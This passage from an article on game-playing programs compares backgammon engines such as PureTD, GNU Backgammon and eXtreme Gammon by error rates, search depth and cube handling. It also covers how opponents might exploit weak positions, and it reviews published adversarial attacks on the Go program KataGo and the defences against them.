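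The rollouts used as the correct answers in 2010 contained errors totalling 6.339 when checked against the 2012 rollouts. That is more than eXtreme Gammon 2's total when it chose its moves with Roller++. Some of the difference between the two sets of rollouts may come from mistakes in the newer set. *Which Backgammon Program Is Strongest?* presumes that most of it comes from the older set, which seems reasonable because the newer rollouts were longer and used a stronger program.

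But eXtreme Gammon 2 was scored against its own rollouts, which might repeat its mistakes. The first version also benefited from the new reference answers, with totals 3.1 to 4.9 points lower in 2012 for all five of its settings that appear in both tests. Either more accurate answers or errors shared by both versions would explain this. New totals for GNU Backgammon and Snowie would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the 2012 update gives none for their ordinary settings.

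A later test by the playing site Backgammon Galaxy compared the programs' equity estimates with deep rollouts from both eXtreme Gammon and GNU Backgammon. It used 1,721 positions in which the site's users had blundered, and evaluated each with and without a double. eXtreme Gammon's Roller++ was off by an average of 0.022 from eXtreme Gammon's rollouts and 0.021 from GNU Backgammon's. GNU Backgammon, looking four turns ahead, was off by 0.043 and 0.037. eXtreme Gammon's advantage therefore doesn't depend on using its own rollouts as the answers, at least for estimating equity. The two sets of rollouts differed from each other by 0.017 on average, so differences of that size are little evidence of which program is right.

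Depreli's method can't detect a mistake that all the programs make, because he rolled out only the positions where they disagreed. The positions also came from games between programs. People may play more back games, where some players thought Snowie was stronger, so Snowie might have scored better on positions from human games. Backgammon Galaxy's positions came from human games, but its users were playing normally and weren't trying to find positions that the programs misjudge.

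## How much of the strength comes from the network and how much from search

The strongest programs combine a learned network with search, so their results alone don't show how much each contributes. One way to separate their effects is to keep the network fixed and add look-ahead one turn at a time. Strehl did this in 2026 with PureTD, GNU Backgammon and Open Sage, a new free program that divides positions among 21 small networks.

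### PureTD's network and training

PureTD resembles Tesauro's first self-taught networks but is much larger. It has 196 inputs for the raw board and four for the doubling cube, with no expert features. These inputs feed four hidden layers, and the network has 563,000 weights, about 70 times as many as Tesauro's network with 40 hidden units. Its single output estimates equity with the cube in play.

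Training ran in rounds of 1,000 self-play games. After each round, the program adjusted the weights to bring its estimate for every position closer to a target. For a position $x$ in which a player is about to roll, Strehl used two kinds of target:

$$y_{\text{sampled}}(x) = \max_m V(x,d,m), \qquad y_{\text{exact}}(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{21} p_d \max_m V(x,d,m)$$

Here $V(x,d,m)$ is the network's estimate, from that player's side, after move $m$ with roll $d$. The sampled target uses only the roll that came up in the game, as TD-Gammon did with λ = 0. The exact target averages over all 21 rolls, as a search one turn deep would. With this target, the network is trained to output the result of that search directly. Some of PureTD's strength therefore comes from search, even when it plays without look-ahead.

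Strehl developed the main network over several months, then wrote a shorter training recipe and ran it twice from random weights. The recipe starts with 80 hidden units and enlarges the network in stages, keeping what it has learned. It uses about 60 million games with sampled targets and 190 million with exact targets, which takes about 70 hours on one workstation. Both runs produced networks within about 0.001 points per game of the main one.

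### What each turn of look-ahead adds

The table gives each program's PR over 1,000 self-play games with the cube, with 95% intervals.

| Turns of look-ahead | PureTD | GNU Backgammon | Open Sage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 (0.76–0.84) | 2.21 (2.12–2.30) | 2.11 (2.02–2.20) |
| 1 | 0.40 (0.37–0.44) | 1.25 (1.20–1.32) | 1.24 (1.18–1.29) |
| 2 | 0.29 (0.26–0.33) | 0.51 (0.48–0.55) | 0.40 (0.37–0.43) |

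Even without look-ahead, PureTD is well past the superhuman threshold of about 2. GNU Backgammon's network alone plays at about the level of the few humans who hold the highest title, and looking one turn ahead makes it clearly stronger than they are.

Most of the strength comes from the learned evaluation. In Tesauro and Galperin's 1996 test, a player that moved at random lost 0.330 points per move, equivalent to a PR of 165. PureTD has a PR of 0.29 with two turns of look-ahead. Its network accounts for nearly all of that improvement, and the look-ahead accounts for the last half point of PR. The comparison with random play is rough because the 1996 test used different positions and another program's rollouts.

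The weaker networks gain more from search. Searching one turn ahead lowers GNU Backgammon's PR by 0.96 and PureTD's by 0.40, and searching a second turn lowers them by a further 0.74 and 0.11. This makes sense because training on exact targets has already removed many of the turn-to-turn inconsistencies that search repairs. PureTD's second-turn search was also narrower, examining only the opponent's most promising replies in depth.

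The results of head-to-head games don't depend on eXtreme Gammon's evaluations. PureTD played without look-ahead in all of them. It played 10 million games against GNU Backgammon at each of the first two settings and 2 million for each of the other rows. No game counted for more than 128 points, because the doubling cube reached extreme values in about two games per million.

| Opponent | Turns of look-ahead | PureTD's average result | 95% interval | Opponent's checker plays per second |
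|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Backgammon | 0 | +0.085 | +0.084 to +0.087 | 41,600 |
| GNU Backgammon | 1 | +0.027 | +0.025 to +0.029 | 1,440 |
| GNU Backgammon | 2 | −0.021 | −0.025 to −0.017 | 75 |
| Open Sage | 0 | +0.080 | +0.075 to +0.084 | 20,300 |
| Open Sage | 1 | +0.024 | +0.020 to +0.028 | 52 |

These margins agree well with the Performance Ratings. In all five rows, a one-point difference in PR corresponds to 0.05 to 0.07 points per game. By subtraction, the first turn of look-ahead adds about 0.058 points per game to GNU Backgammon's results, and the second adds about 0.048.

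PureTD chooses about 5,640 checker plays per second without look-ahead. That is about a seventh of GNU Backgammon's speed when neither looks ahead, but nearly four times its speed with one turn and 75 times its speed with two. (Open Sage's speed with one turn is for the full search used in these games. A trimmed version manages about 1,200 plays per second and nearly always picks the same move.)

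The larger network also does well when both programs search. With one turn of look-ahead, PureTD chooses 64 plays per second and has a PR of 0.40. GNU Backgammon is about as fast with two turns, but its PR is 0.51. These speeds depend partly on how well the code is written. Faster evaluation code written by Anthropic's AI model Claude raised PureTD's speed with one turn of look-ahead to 475 plays per second.

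Deeper search keeps reducing error, but computing time rises much faster than accuracy. In the 2012 update of Depreli's test, eXtreme Gammon 2's total error fell from 16.3 with two turns to 12.0 with three and 9.2 with four, so each extra turn removed about a quarter of the remaining error. Each extra turn makes Open Sage's calculation roughly 20 times slower, by its own estimate. Truncated rollouts use the time better. In the 2010 test, eXtreme Gammon's Roller+, which uses them, had a total error of 16.4, compared with 22.8 for a search four turns deep.

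### Stochastic MuZero's large searches

DeepMind's Stochastic MuZero searches using a learned model of the game's rules. Its predecessor, MuZero, could do this only for games in which each move has one definite result. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou et al., 2022) extended the method to games with chance.

The new program splits each turn into a move and a random event. It builds a search tree one line at a time, trying the moves that look best more often and picking each random event according to its learned probability. Schrittwieser (2022), a co-author, reports in a post also titled *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* that in backgammon the program learned a distribution with 21 outcomes, one for each distinct roll.

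Stochastic MuZero played better when it searched more positions per move. With large searches, it beat GNU Backgammon set to look three turns ahead. Schrittwieser points out that these searches were still much smaller than GNU Backgammon's, which examines several million positions on average at that setting. A selective search can therefore gain more strength per position examined than one that expands every roll to the same depth.

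However, a large network takes longer to evaluate each position, so the number of positions evaluated doesn't measure the time taken. Strehl notes that the 2022 work did not fully compare the program's strength with the computation it needs. It also left out money play with the cube, and the program is not public. The result also doesn't show how much search adds to a trained network, because the MuZero method uses search to produce its training targets as well.

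### Learning the cube instead of calculating it

Most programs, including GNU Backgammon and eXtreme Gammon, add the cube to a network trained without it, using formulas that Rick Janowski published in 1993. These mix two extremes:

$$E = (1-x)\,E_{\text{dead}} + x\,E_{\text{live}}$$

$E_{\text{dead}}$ is the equity if nobody will double again, and $E_{\text{live}}$ is the equity if players can always double at the ideal moment. GNU Backgammon sets $x$ to 0.76 in contact positions when it looks at most one turn ahead.

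Consider a player who has been offered a double, in a position with no gammon chances and a probability $p$ of winning. With a dead cube, the equity after accepting is $2p - 1$ per unit of the new stake. With a fully live cube, the player can win the game by redoubling as soon as $p$ reaches 80%, and below that point the equity is $2.5p - 1$. The mixture is

$$E = 0.24(2p-1) + 0.76(2.5p-1) = 2.38p - 1$$

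Accepting a double is right when $E$ is at least −0.5, which means $p$ must be at least 21%. Without the value of owning the cube, $p$ would have to be at least 25%.

The formula depends only on the outcome probabilities and the broad type of position, so two contact positions with the same probabilities get the same cube value, even if the next roll will probably decide one game while the other will develop slowly. This is a weakness because a good time to double is just before a large swing.

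PureTD treats doubling as a move that comes before the roll, an idea Strehl took from a 2020 paper by Andrew Lin. Three of its cube inputs encode who owns the cube, and the fourth encodes whether the player still has to decide about doubling. An early version without the fourth input failed to double in obvious cases, because the network had to give a position the same value before the decision and after the player had chosen not to double. If the opponent should decline a double, the position is worth exactly 1 point before the decision, because the player can double and win, but it may be worth only 0.8 once the player has chosen not to double.

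To measure the benefit, Strehl trained a second network with the same hidden layers on games without the cube, then added GNU Backgammon's version of the formulas. Over 10 million games without look-ahead, PureTD beat this network by an average of 0.0146 points per game (0.0128 to 0.0163). PureTD's PR was 0.80, against 1.13 for the other network, and most of the difference came from cube decisions. In two later comparisons, the formula-based network had trained on more games than PureTD, but PureTD's margin was about the same (0.0159 and 0.0151 points).

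This gain is about a quarter of what GNU Backgammon gets from its first turn of look-ahead. Some of it comes from checker play, because the cube changes which moves are best. Over 20,000 games, Strehl collected the decisions on which the two networks disagreed and had GNU Backgammon grade them, looking four turns ahead. PureTD gained 0.0054 points per game on cube decisions and 0.0040 on checker plays. The cube gain came from better timing of doubles, but when PureTD declined a double that the formulas would have accepted, accepting was slightly better on average.

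GNU Backgammon uses the formulas itself, so it may have undervalued some of PureTD's choices. The comparison also covers only play without look-ahead. Search would probably reduce the advantage, because a program that looks a turn ahead can directly detect a large swing on the next roll.

### Why some self-play runs stalled

At least four other strong programs appeared in 2026. Training is documented for three of them, Open Sage, Raccoon and Backgammon-NN. According to Strehl, all three developers first tried self-play, reached a plateau well below their final strength and then trained on GNU Backgammon's evaluations.

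- Open Sage learned from GNU Backgammon's published rollouts. In its developers' tests, its truncated rollouts were about as strong as eXtreme Gammon's Roller++, with weak evidence that they were slightly stronger.
- Raccoon learned to reproduce GNU Backgammon's evaluations with two turns of look-ahead. Without look-ahead or the cube, it beats GNU Backgammon by about 0.047 points per game, but it evaluates roughly 3,500 times fewer positions per second.
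- Backgammon-NN trained on 22.5 million positions that GNU Backgammon had evaluated with two turns of look-ahead. Whittington (2026), in *New Release*, puts it level with GNU Backgammon when neither looks ahead. Choosing its moves by rollout, it won 514 of 1,000 eleven-point matches against GNU Backgammon looking four turns ahead, too close to show which was stronger.

The fourth program, HedgeHog, has no published training method. When neither program looks ahead, its strongest public network loses 0.048 points per game to PureTD with the doubling cube and 0.013 without it.

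Self-play can avoid a plateau. The developers of BGBlitz and of an unreleased program called Octopus also report superhuman play from self-play alone. Strehl tested whether sampled targets could cause stalling by continuing to train one network with either exact or sampled targets. The network had already learned from sampled targets and, in games without the doubling cube, was 0.028 points per game weaker than the finished version. It made up the whole difference in 65 million games with exact targets. With sampled targets and the same learning rate, it fell to 0.044 behind after 358 million games. The best of seven lower learning rates with sampled targets left it 0.026 behind.

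The likely reason is the luck in the sampled targets. The result of a game without the cube has a standard deviation of about 1.39 points. If the game lasts about 55 rolls, a single roll typically changes the value of the position by 1.39/√55, or about 0.19 points, while PureTD's average loss per decision is only 0.0016 points. A high learning rate lets the luck disturb what the network has learned, while a low one averages it out but makes progress very slow.

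This stall was different from the mediocre stable states that Pollack and Blair described, because self-play could still improve the network. Both runs began with the same one and continued to learn only from self-play, and more accurate targets were enough to restart the network's progress.

Some developers may also stop training too early. PureTD's main network seemed to have finished improving, but another 500 million training games made it 0.0069 points per game stronger. Each block of 100 million games added between 0.0005 and 0.0026. Even 10 million ordinary test games with the cube have a margin of error of nearly 0.002, so steady progress can look like a plateau. To detect the progress, Strehl had to play each dice sequence twice, with the players swapping sides, and subtract the luck.

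Network size matters too. A version of PureTD with one hidden layer lost to the main network by 0.158 points per game, and a version with two lost by 0.025. The largest version, with nearly 1.1 million weights, beat the main network by 0.016. The smaller versions would have benefited from more training, so these figures overstate the effect of size. Nor can small networks explain every stall, because Raccoon's network is very large and its self-play still reached a plateau. Strehl's experiment identifies one cause in one training system, and the other developers may have met different obstacles.

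### What a low PR leaves out

Strehl calculated PR with eXtreme Gammon's Roller++, so the figures leave out any mistakes that PureTD and eXtreme Gammon share and count some of PureTD's plays as errors when they are better than eXtreme Gammon's choice.

These false errors matter more as PR approaches zero. eXtreme Gammon counts PureTD's hit in the disputed 5-2 as a loss of at least 0.2 points. If one decision in a thousand were like this and PureTD were right every time, the false errors would add 500 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1 to its PR, about a third of its PR with two turns of look-ahead.

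Depreli's tests suggest that Roller++ is usually more accurate than that. Its total error of 4.232 over about 38,500 decisions equals a PR of about 0.055. But the answers counted as correct in those tests came from eXtreme Gammon's own rollouts.

The head-to-head results are a useful check on PR, because a program can't win points by agreeing with eXtreme Gammon. They show that PureTD's lower PR reflects better play against GNU Backgammon and Open Sage, but they also fail to reveal errors that both players share. Programs trained on GNU Backgammon's evaluations are especially likely to share its errors.

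PureTD learned without any other program's games or evaluations, so its close agreement with eXtreme Gammon is good evidence that both are nearly right in ordinary positions. The evidence is much weaker for positions that strong players rarely reach. PureTD trained on few of them, and the same may be true of eXtreme Gammon. Such positions are also too rare in 1,000 self-play games to affect PR much.

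## Positions the programs misplay, and whether an opponent can exploit them

Strong players seldom reach the positions that backgammon programs play worst, but these weaknesses are known. In December 2019, Timothy Chow told GNU Backgammon's developers that their program and eXtreme Gammon had "one glaring hole". He meant extreme back games and two tasks that tend to follow from them, rolling a prime most of the way round the board and containing a checker when one's own checkers are scattered everywhere. In an earlier message to the developers, signed Joseph, Heled had also remarked how poor computer players were at back games, "GNUBG especially".

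### Superbackgames, snakes and late containment

Chow wrote that the programs give nonsensical doubling advice in one superbackgame position, whatever the search depth, move filter or rollout setting. A superbackgame is a back game in which nearly all of one side's checkers are back. In Chow's position, Black has five checkers on each of the 6-, 4- and 2-points, and White has five on each of Black's 5-, 3- and 1-points. White's checkers must move 5 × (20 + 22 + 24) = 330 spaces to bear off and Black's only 60, so White can win only by hitting a late shot. White must then hold the hit checker back while bringing fifteen checkers round from the far side of the board.

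Nobody has an exact answer for that position, so it is hard to say how wrong the programs are. Chow therefore preferred to argue from a simpler one, from a newsgroup discussion started by mu...@compuplus.net (2020), *TD-Gammon, NN, AI, human bias, etc*. Player X has two checkers on every point of O's home board and three on O's 7-point. O has borne off fourteen checkers and has one left elsewhere. Players call X's formation a snake, and X has to roll this prime home. X puts a spare checker on the point directly in front of the prime, covers it on a later turn, brings up the checkers from the rear, and repeats this manoeuvre. To finish with two checkers on each home point and the three spares on the 6-point, X has to move 252 spaces, which takes about 31 average rolls. Chow thought it clear that people do this far better than programs.

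Frank Berger, who wrote BGBlitz, doubted this at first, having just played two snake games against the program. He then tried Chow's exact position and took back part of what he had said. BGBlitz built a prime in its own half of the board but didn't roll the existing one through the middle. Berger found in the code that one of the hand-designed inputs detected primes only from the opponent's bar onwards. Chow recalled a similar observation by Woolsey, that Snowie began to play badly once a six-point prime reached about the 13-point.

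Axel Reichert suggested a harder test in the same discussion. X has a full prime from the 7-point to the 12-point and three more checkers on the 13-point. O has two checkers behind it, on X's 1- and 2-points, and has borne off the other thirteen. Reichert played X against GNU Backgammon and rolled the prime home, but O's two checkers often ended up together at its edge, leaving O unable to move. X then had to decide whether to clear the prime from the rear or set a trap, hoping to let only one checker escape and pick up the other later. Reichert reported that GNU Backgammon's evaluation of these positions differed considerably from a full rollout, but he gave no figures.

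In the snake and in Reichert's position, one side faces dozens of difficult decisions while the other faces almost none. This kind of imbalance also makes rollouts unreliable.

### Chow's game against eXtreme Gammon

Chow had met the problem in a seven-point match against eXtreme Gammon in May 2015. When Nikos Papachristou said in a thread on the mailing list with Heled and others that the programs were very close to perfection, Chow replied with a game from that match in which the program had made many obvious blunders. It played a double 2 as 10/8 6/4(3), a move that, according to Chow, no halfway decent player would have among their top 50.

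Papachristou ran the position through GNU Backgammon with four turns of look-ahead. Papachristou thought the correct play was 13/7* 5/3*, which hits two checkers, but the program ranked it only 49th. By default, the program keeps only 16 moves after a first evaluation without look-ahead, so it had discarded the double hit before searching. When Papachristou widened the filter to 50 moves, the program took a minute or two and ranked the double hit first, with an equity of +0.164. Its previous choice, 18/16 13/7*, stayed at +0.138.

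Papachristou suspected that something similar had happened to eXtreme Gammon, and concluded that deeper search makes up for the programs' occasional errors. Chow called this conclusion wildly optimistic and said Papachristou had been lucky with this position. Filtering also leaves most of the blunder unexplained, since GNU Backgammon lost only 0.026 by its own estimate when it discarded the double hit, and it still chose a sensible play. A filter can remove the best move, but a program chooses a terrible one only if its evaluation also ranks terrible moves highly.

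The double hit may not have been best. With two turns of look-ahead, Michel got +0.174 for 18/16 13/7* and +0.155 for 10/4 6/4, and thought either could easily be better. Neither analysis had eXtreme Gammon's play among its leading moves. Chow had expected GNU Backgammon to go wrong in similar positions, if not in this one, but it didn't repeat the blunder here.

Pruning hardly matters in ordinary games. Strehl had GNU Backgammon, looking one turn ahead, play 10 million games against PureTD with its usual pruning and another 10 million without it. GNU Backgammon lost 0.0272 points per game with pruning and 0.0278 without, a difference well within the margin of error. A test of average strength therefore can't detect this kind of fault, because in ordinary positions a good move is rarely ranked 49th at first.

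One possible remedy is to train the network on odd positions. Chow recalled that people had tried this with superbackgames and snakes, and that it had seemed to make the programs worse at other positions. But Michel reported that adding containment positions to GNU Backgammon's training data had made a substantial difference, with no obvious harm to normal play. These positions started with six to ten checkers far from home facing one or two stragglers.

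Michel's result is better evidence than Chow's recollection, which lacked details, but a few hundred extra positions may be too few to cause harm. Heled, by contrast, had tried for a long time to train a network for back games and failed. Chow also cited a revised book by Robert Wachtel as anecdotal evidence that eXtreme Gammon had become much better at one family of late containment positions. So the weak areas have shrunk since Snowie 3, but some remain.

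### What steering gains and what it costs

Heled asked whether an opponent could reliably reach such positions against a program and win from its ignorance. He doubted it. To see what an opponent would need, suppose we know the equity of every position under perfect play, measured from the opponent's side. During a game this value changes in three ways:

- The dice raise or lower it. Call the change on turn $t$ the luck, $L_t$. It averages zero.
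- The program makes a mistake, which raises it by $g_t$.
- The opponent makes a mistake, deliberate or not, which lowers it by $c_t$.

A perfect move leaves the value unchanged. If the game starts at value $V^*_0$ and ends with score $G$, the changes must add up to the difference:

$$G - V^*_0 = \sum_t L_t + \sum_t g_t - \sum_t c_t$$

Zare calls this the fundamental equation of luck and skill. Backgammon starts at zero, before the players know who moves first, and luck averages zero. The average result is therefore

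$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t g_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]$$

An opponent's average gain is the equity the program loses through its errors minus the equity the opponent loses through their own. Steering towards a back game usually means making slightly wrong moves, and the equity lost on those moves counts against the opponent even in games where the plan fails.

Suppose the concessions cost an average of $c$ = 0.10 points per game, the opponent reaches the weak position with probability $p$ = 0.20, and the program's errors there are worth $g$ = 0.40 more than the opponent's. Ignoring mistakes elsewhere in the game, the average gain is

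$$pg - c = 0.20 \times 0.40 - 0.10 = -0.02$$

The program has a serious weakness, and the opponent loses by aiming for it. If the other two numbers stay the same, the plan becomes profitable in any of these cases:

- The opponent reaches the position more than 25% of the time.
- The opponent gains more than 0.50 there.
- The concessions cost less than 0.08.

Half a point is a lot to gain from errors in one game. The overturned back-game verdicts on Fortuitous Press's list were wrong by 0.053 points on average and by 0.169 at most. With the stake unchanged, it would take nine or ten average errors, or three of the largest, to add up to half a point. But superbackgames last for dozens of turns, so there is room for many errors. In eXtreme Gammon's test of its trimmed move list, a single back game lost 0.652 points.

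The success rate also depends on the program, because a player can have twelve checkers sent back only if the program hits them. A program that overrates its side of a back game will be more likely to hit, so the misjudgement that makes the position profitable also makes it easier to reach. This weakens the usual defence of the programs, that such positions hardly ever arise, because their rarity depends on both players trying to avoid them.

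A human opponent must also make up for weaker play overall. A player with a PR of 2.5, the limit for the highest title, is about two PR points worse than GNU Backgammon with two turns of look-ahead. In Strehl's matches, each PR point was worth 0.05 to 0.07 points per game, so this player would lose at least 0.10 points per game in normal play. Given the concessions and the gain above, the player would have to reach the weak position in about half of all games to break even.

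### How the cube raises the stakes

The doubling cube multiplies later errors. Two of the mistakes on Fortuitous Press's list suggest how a cube trap could work. In one position, the side playing against a back game doubles when it should wait, an error of 0.095. The opponent accepts and owns the cube at 2. In the other, the back-game player has hit the late shot and redoubles, and the other side accepts when it should decline. That error is 0.169 per unit of the stake, or 0.338 with the cube at 2.

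If both mistakes occurred in one game, together they would be worth 0.433. If the hit and the second mistake followed the first only a quarter of the time, the average would be 0.095 + 0.338/4, or about 0.18. The two positions are unrelated examples from a book, so the sum is only an illustration. eXtreme Gammon 2 corrected both verdicts, but the same pattern could still occur in positions it misjudges.

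During the matches between PureTD and GNU Backgammon, Strehl noticed that roughly two games per million turned into complicated back games that neither program evaluated accurately, and both sides kept redoubling aggressively. In one of these games, which PureTD won, the stake reached $2^{27}$, or about 134 million points. That game alone raised PureTD's average over 10 million games from 0.027 points to about 13.

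| Opponent of PureTD | Turns of look-ahead | Games | Games worth more than 128 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Backgammon | 0 | 10 million | 13 |
| GNU Backgammon | 1 | 10 million | 30 |
| Open Sage | 0 | 2 million | 0 |
| Open Sage | 1 | 2 million | 0 |
| PureTD's own method with cube formulas | 0 | 10 million | 0 |

At the rates in the first two rows, the Open Sage matches should have produced eight or nine runaway games, so their absence is very unlikely to be luck. These games must depend on the particular pair of programs. They may occur only when each program thinks it is the favourite. Two networks trained in the same way would usually agree about who is ahead, and then one of them would decline a double.

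Chow expected, both in his 2019 message and in the newsgroup, that a program trained with the methods of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught player of chess, Go and shogi, would finally play superbackgames well. The runaway games partly test this prediction, because PureTD learned by self-play, though without AlphaZero's tree search. PureTD has no hand-designed inputs, so it can't have BGBlitz's particular blind spot, but it still got into back games it couldn't play well.

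With Strehl's cap of 128 points per game, two runaway games per million can change the average by at most 2 × 128 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 0.0003 points. Strehl argues that the cap hides no major weakness, because the right play is the same at every cube value from 2 upwards, but allows a possible exception for the complicated back games themselves. An opponent trying to exploit the program would aim for those games. If the opponent could bring about a runaway game once in a thousand games and win an average of 12.8 points from it, a tenth of the cap, the gain would be 0.0128 points per game. Without the cap, the gain has no obvious limit.

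### Attempts by people

The only specific report of successful exploitation comes from Chow's answer to Heled. Chow had done some experiments of this kind but cited the findings of players who had spent more time on it. They reportedly found that version 0 of GNU Backgammon and version 1 of eXtreme Gammon, both looking two turns ahead, could be exploited through such positions in money games with an unlimited cube. Stronger settings were reportedly harder, though perhaps not impossible, to exploit.

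Chow's message gives neither the number of games nor the amount won. The program versions are also old. Michel's containment positions went into version 1 of GNU Backgammon, and eXtreme Gammon 2 is much stronger in back games than earlier programs. Chow's account is still plausible, since rare errors matter most when the cube is unlimited.

A winning record is also the weakest evidence under this condition. With a standard deviation of three points per game, a player would need about 14,000 games to show that a gain of 0.05 points per game was probably not luck. If the stakes can reach the millions, the standard deviation has no stable value, and one game can decide the whole series. A player who had won a fortune from a program in back games might have found a weakness or just won one game at very high stakes.

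The program's own analysis can't settle whether an opponent can exploit it. Zare gives the example of a one-point match that JellyFish won against Snowie. Snowie's analysis showed that Snowie had played better, by 0.8% in match-winning chances. Zare then used variance reduction, which has no bias towards either player, and it put JellyFish ahead by 6.8%. The unbiased estimate is so noisy for a single match that Zare thought Snowie's biased figure was probably closer to the truth. Over many games, though, the noise averages out while the bias remains, and the program's own analysis is most likely to miss the errors that an opponent exploits in back games.

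Other accounts offer weaker evidence. In the 2022 discussion started by peps...@gmail.com, a poster signing as MK was sure that quite a number of people could consistently beat the best programs, but offered no record of games. Chow told Heled that his own playing group often steered into wild back games for fun. When one friend bought eXtreme Gammon, the first position he entered was from such a game, and the program's assessment varied wildly as he changed the evaluation level. People can therefore reach these positions when both sides want to, which is much easier than reaching them against a program.

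Chow and Heled disagreed partly because they wanted different things from a program. Heled thought a program that played well from the opening could ignore positions it was very unlikely to reach. Chow wanted to analyse whatever came up in his games, and argued that a fair test would judge a program's play from any legal position. By Chow's standard, the programs clearly fail in some positions. Heled's standard is closer to the question of exploitability, but the ignored positions must be unlikely even when an opponent is trying to reach them.

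### No trained attack

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trained a learning program specifically to beat a fixed, strong backgammon program. Pollack and Blair's training runs against a fixed but weak champion came closest.

Ordinary matches give lower bounds on exploitability. With stakes capped at 128 points, PureTD's wins show that GNU Backgammon without look-ahead can be exploited for at least 0.08 points per game. PureTD without look-ahead is exploitable too, since it loses to GNU Backgammon with two turns of look-ahead. These opponents won by playing better in general. Neither had learned to look for back games, and an opponent that had might win much more.

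The programs' resistance to exploitation has been observed but not measured. People have played against them for three decades, often for money or rating points, and no method of beating the current versions has become established. The strength of this evidence depends on how many players seriously tried to find one, and there is no record of that.

Computing time and programming effort are not much of an obstacle to finding out whether an opponent can learn to exploit GNU Backgammon. PureTD needed about 250 million games to learn backgammon from nothing. If each side makes about 27 plays a game, GNU Backgammon without look-ahead could make one side's moves in that many games in around 45 hours on one processor thread. PureTD's training code is public, and much of it could be reused to train an exploiter, with GNU Backgammon playing the other side.

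Training against GNU Backgammon with two turns of look-ahead would be hundreds of times slower, but an exploiter could train against the fast setting and then play a test match against the slow one. Strehl has already run a match of 2 million games at that depth. Starting some of the exploiter's games from Chow's superbackgame and others from the opening would also help to separate how much the program loses in its weak positions from how often an opponent can get it into them.

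## Why self-trained Go programs were exploited, and which differences from backgammon matter

In late 2022, researchers trained a program purely to beat the Go program KataGo, and the new program won almost every game. Until then, KataGo had seemed about as hard to exploit as the best backgammon programs. It had learned by self-play and was far stronger than any human. Players had used it for three years, as an opponent and for analysis, without finding a reliable way to beat it.

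In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points, and the player who controls more of the board wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it.

### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) started the attacker's network from random weights and had it play frozen copies of KataGo instead of itself. The attacker learned only from its own moves in those games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a stronger version or one that searched more.

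The first attacker got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and repeated the training. The new attacker leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

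KataGo's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. The attacker won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, the attacker still won 97.3%. It won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

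Training the attacker took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Human amateurs beat the attacker, so its wins over KataGo come from a specific flaw in KataGo, whereas PureTD beats GNU Backgammon by playing better in general.

People can copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat anyone. Other players have used the method against several other top programs. Timbers and colleagues had independently trained an attacker against a copy of AlphaZero. According to Wang and colleagues, that attacker won 90% of games when the copy didn't search and 65% when the copy searched with 800 visits.

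### Three defences, and the position in 2026

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with these rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against that network, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

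Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. One was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and a new attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Each layer of a convolutional network passes information only between nearby points, whereas a vision transformer can relate any two points directly. The researchers trained the transformer by self-play until it matched top human players.

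| Program under attack | Attacker's win rate | Program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more of this training | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024, also trained on newer attacks | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

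Every attack in the table uses some kind of ring. The defended programs usually beat the attackers they had trained against, but not new attackers, whose rings differed in size, position or the shape of the group inside. A person who has learned to defend against one ring can defend against the others about as easily, but KataGo's training did not generalize as well.

Another attacker found an unrelated flaw in KataGo's December 2023 network. It got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing and won 91% of games at 512 visits, though more search lowered its win rate.

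The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the final arms-race network at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The attackers in the arms race needed 18 times as much computation as the defence. Defending against a known attack takes little computation, but finding all the others in advance is much harder.

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, and nobody appears to have published a trained attack on a later one. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a series against KataGo and won the next two, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). His wins did not come from the same kind of exploit. Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He won the second game by choosing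 a long, well-studied opening sequence that left KataGo less open space to catch up, and then protecting the lead.

凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Ke Jie, a former world number one, described beating top programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones. He said the player makes chaotic moves and the program follows along until it loses. This sounds like the ring attack, but Ke gave no program versions or results. The weakness has probably survived in some programs, and nobody has measured how far it has shrunk in the latest KataGo.

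### Variety in training

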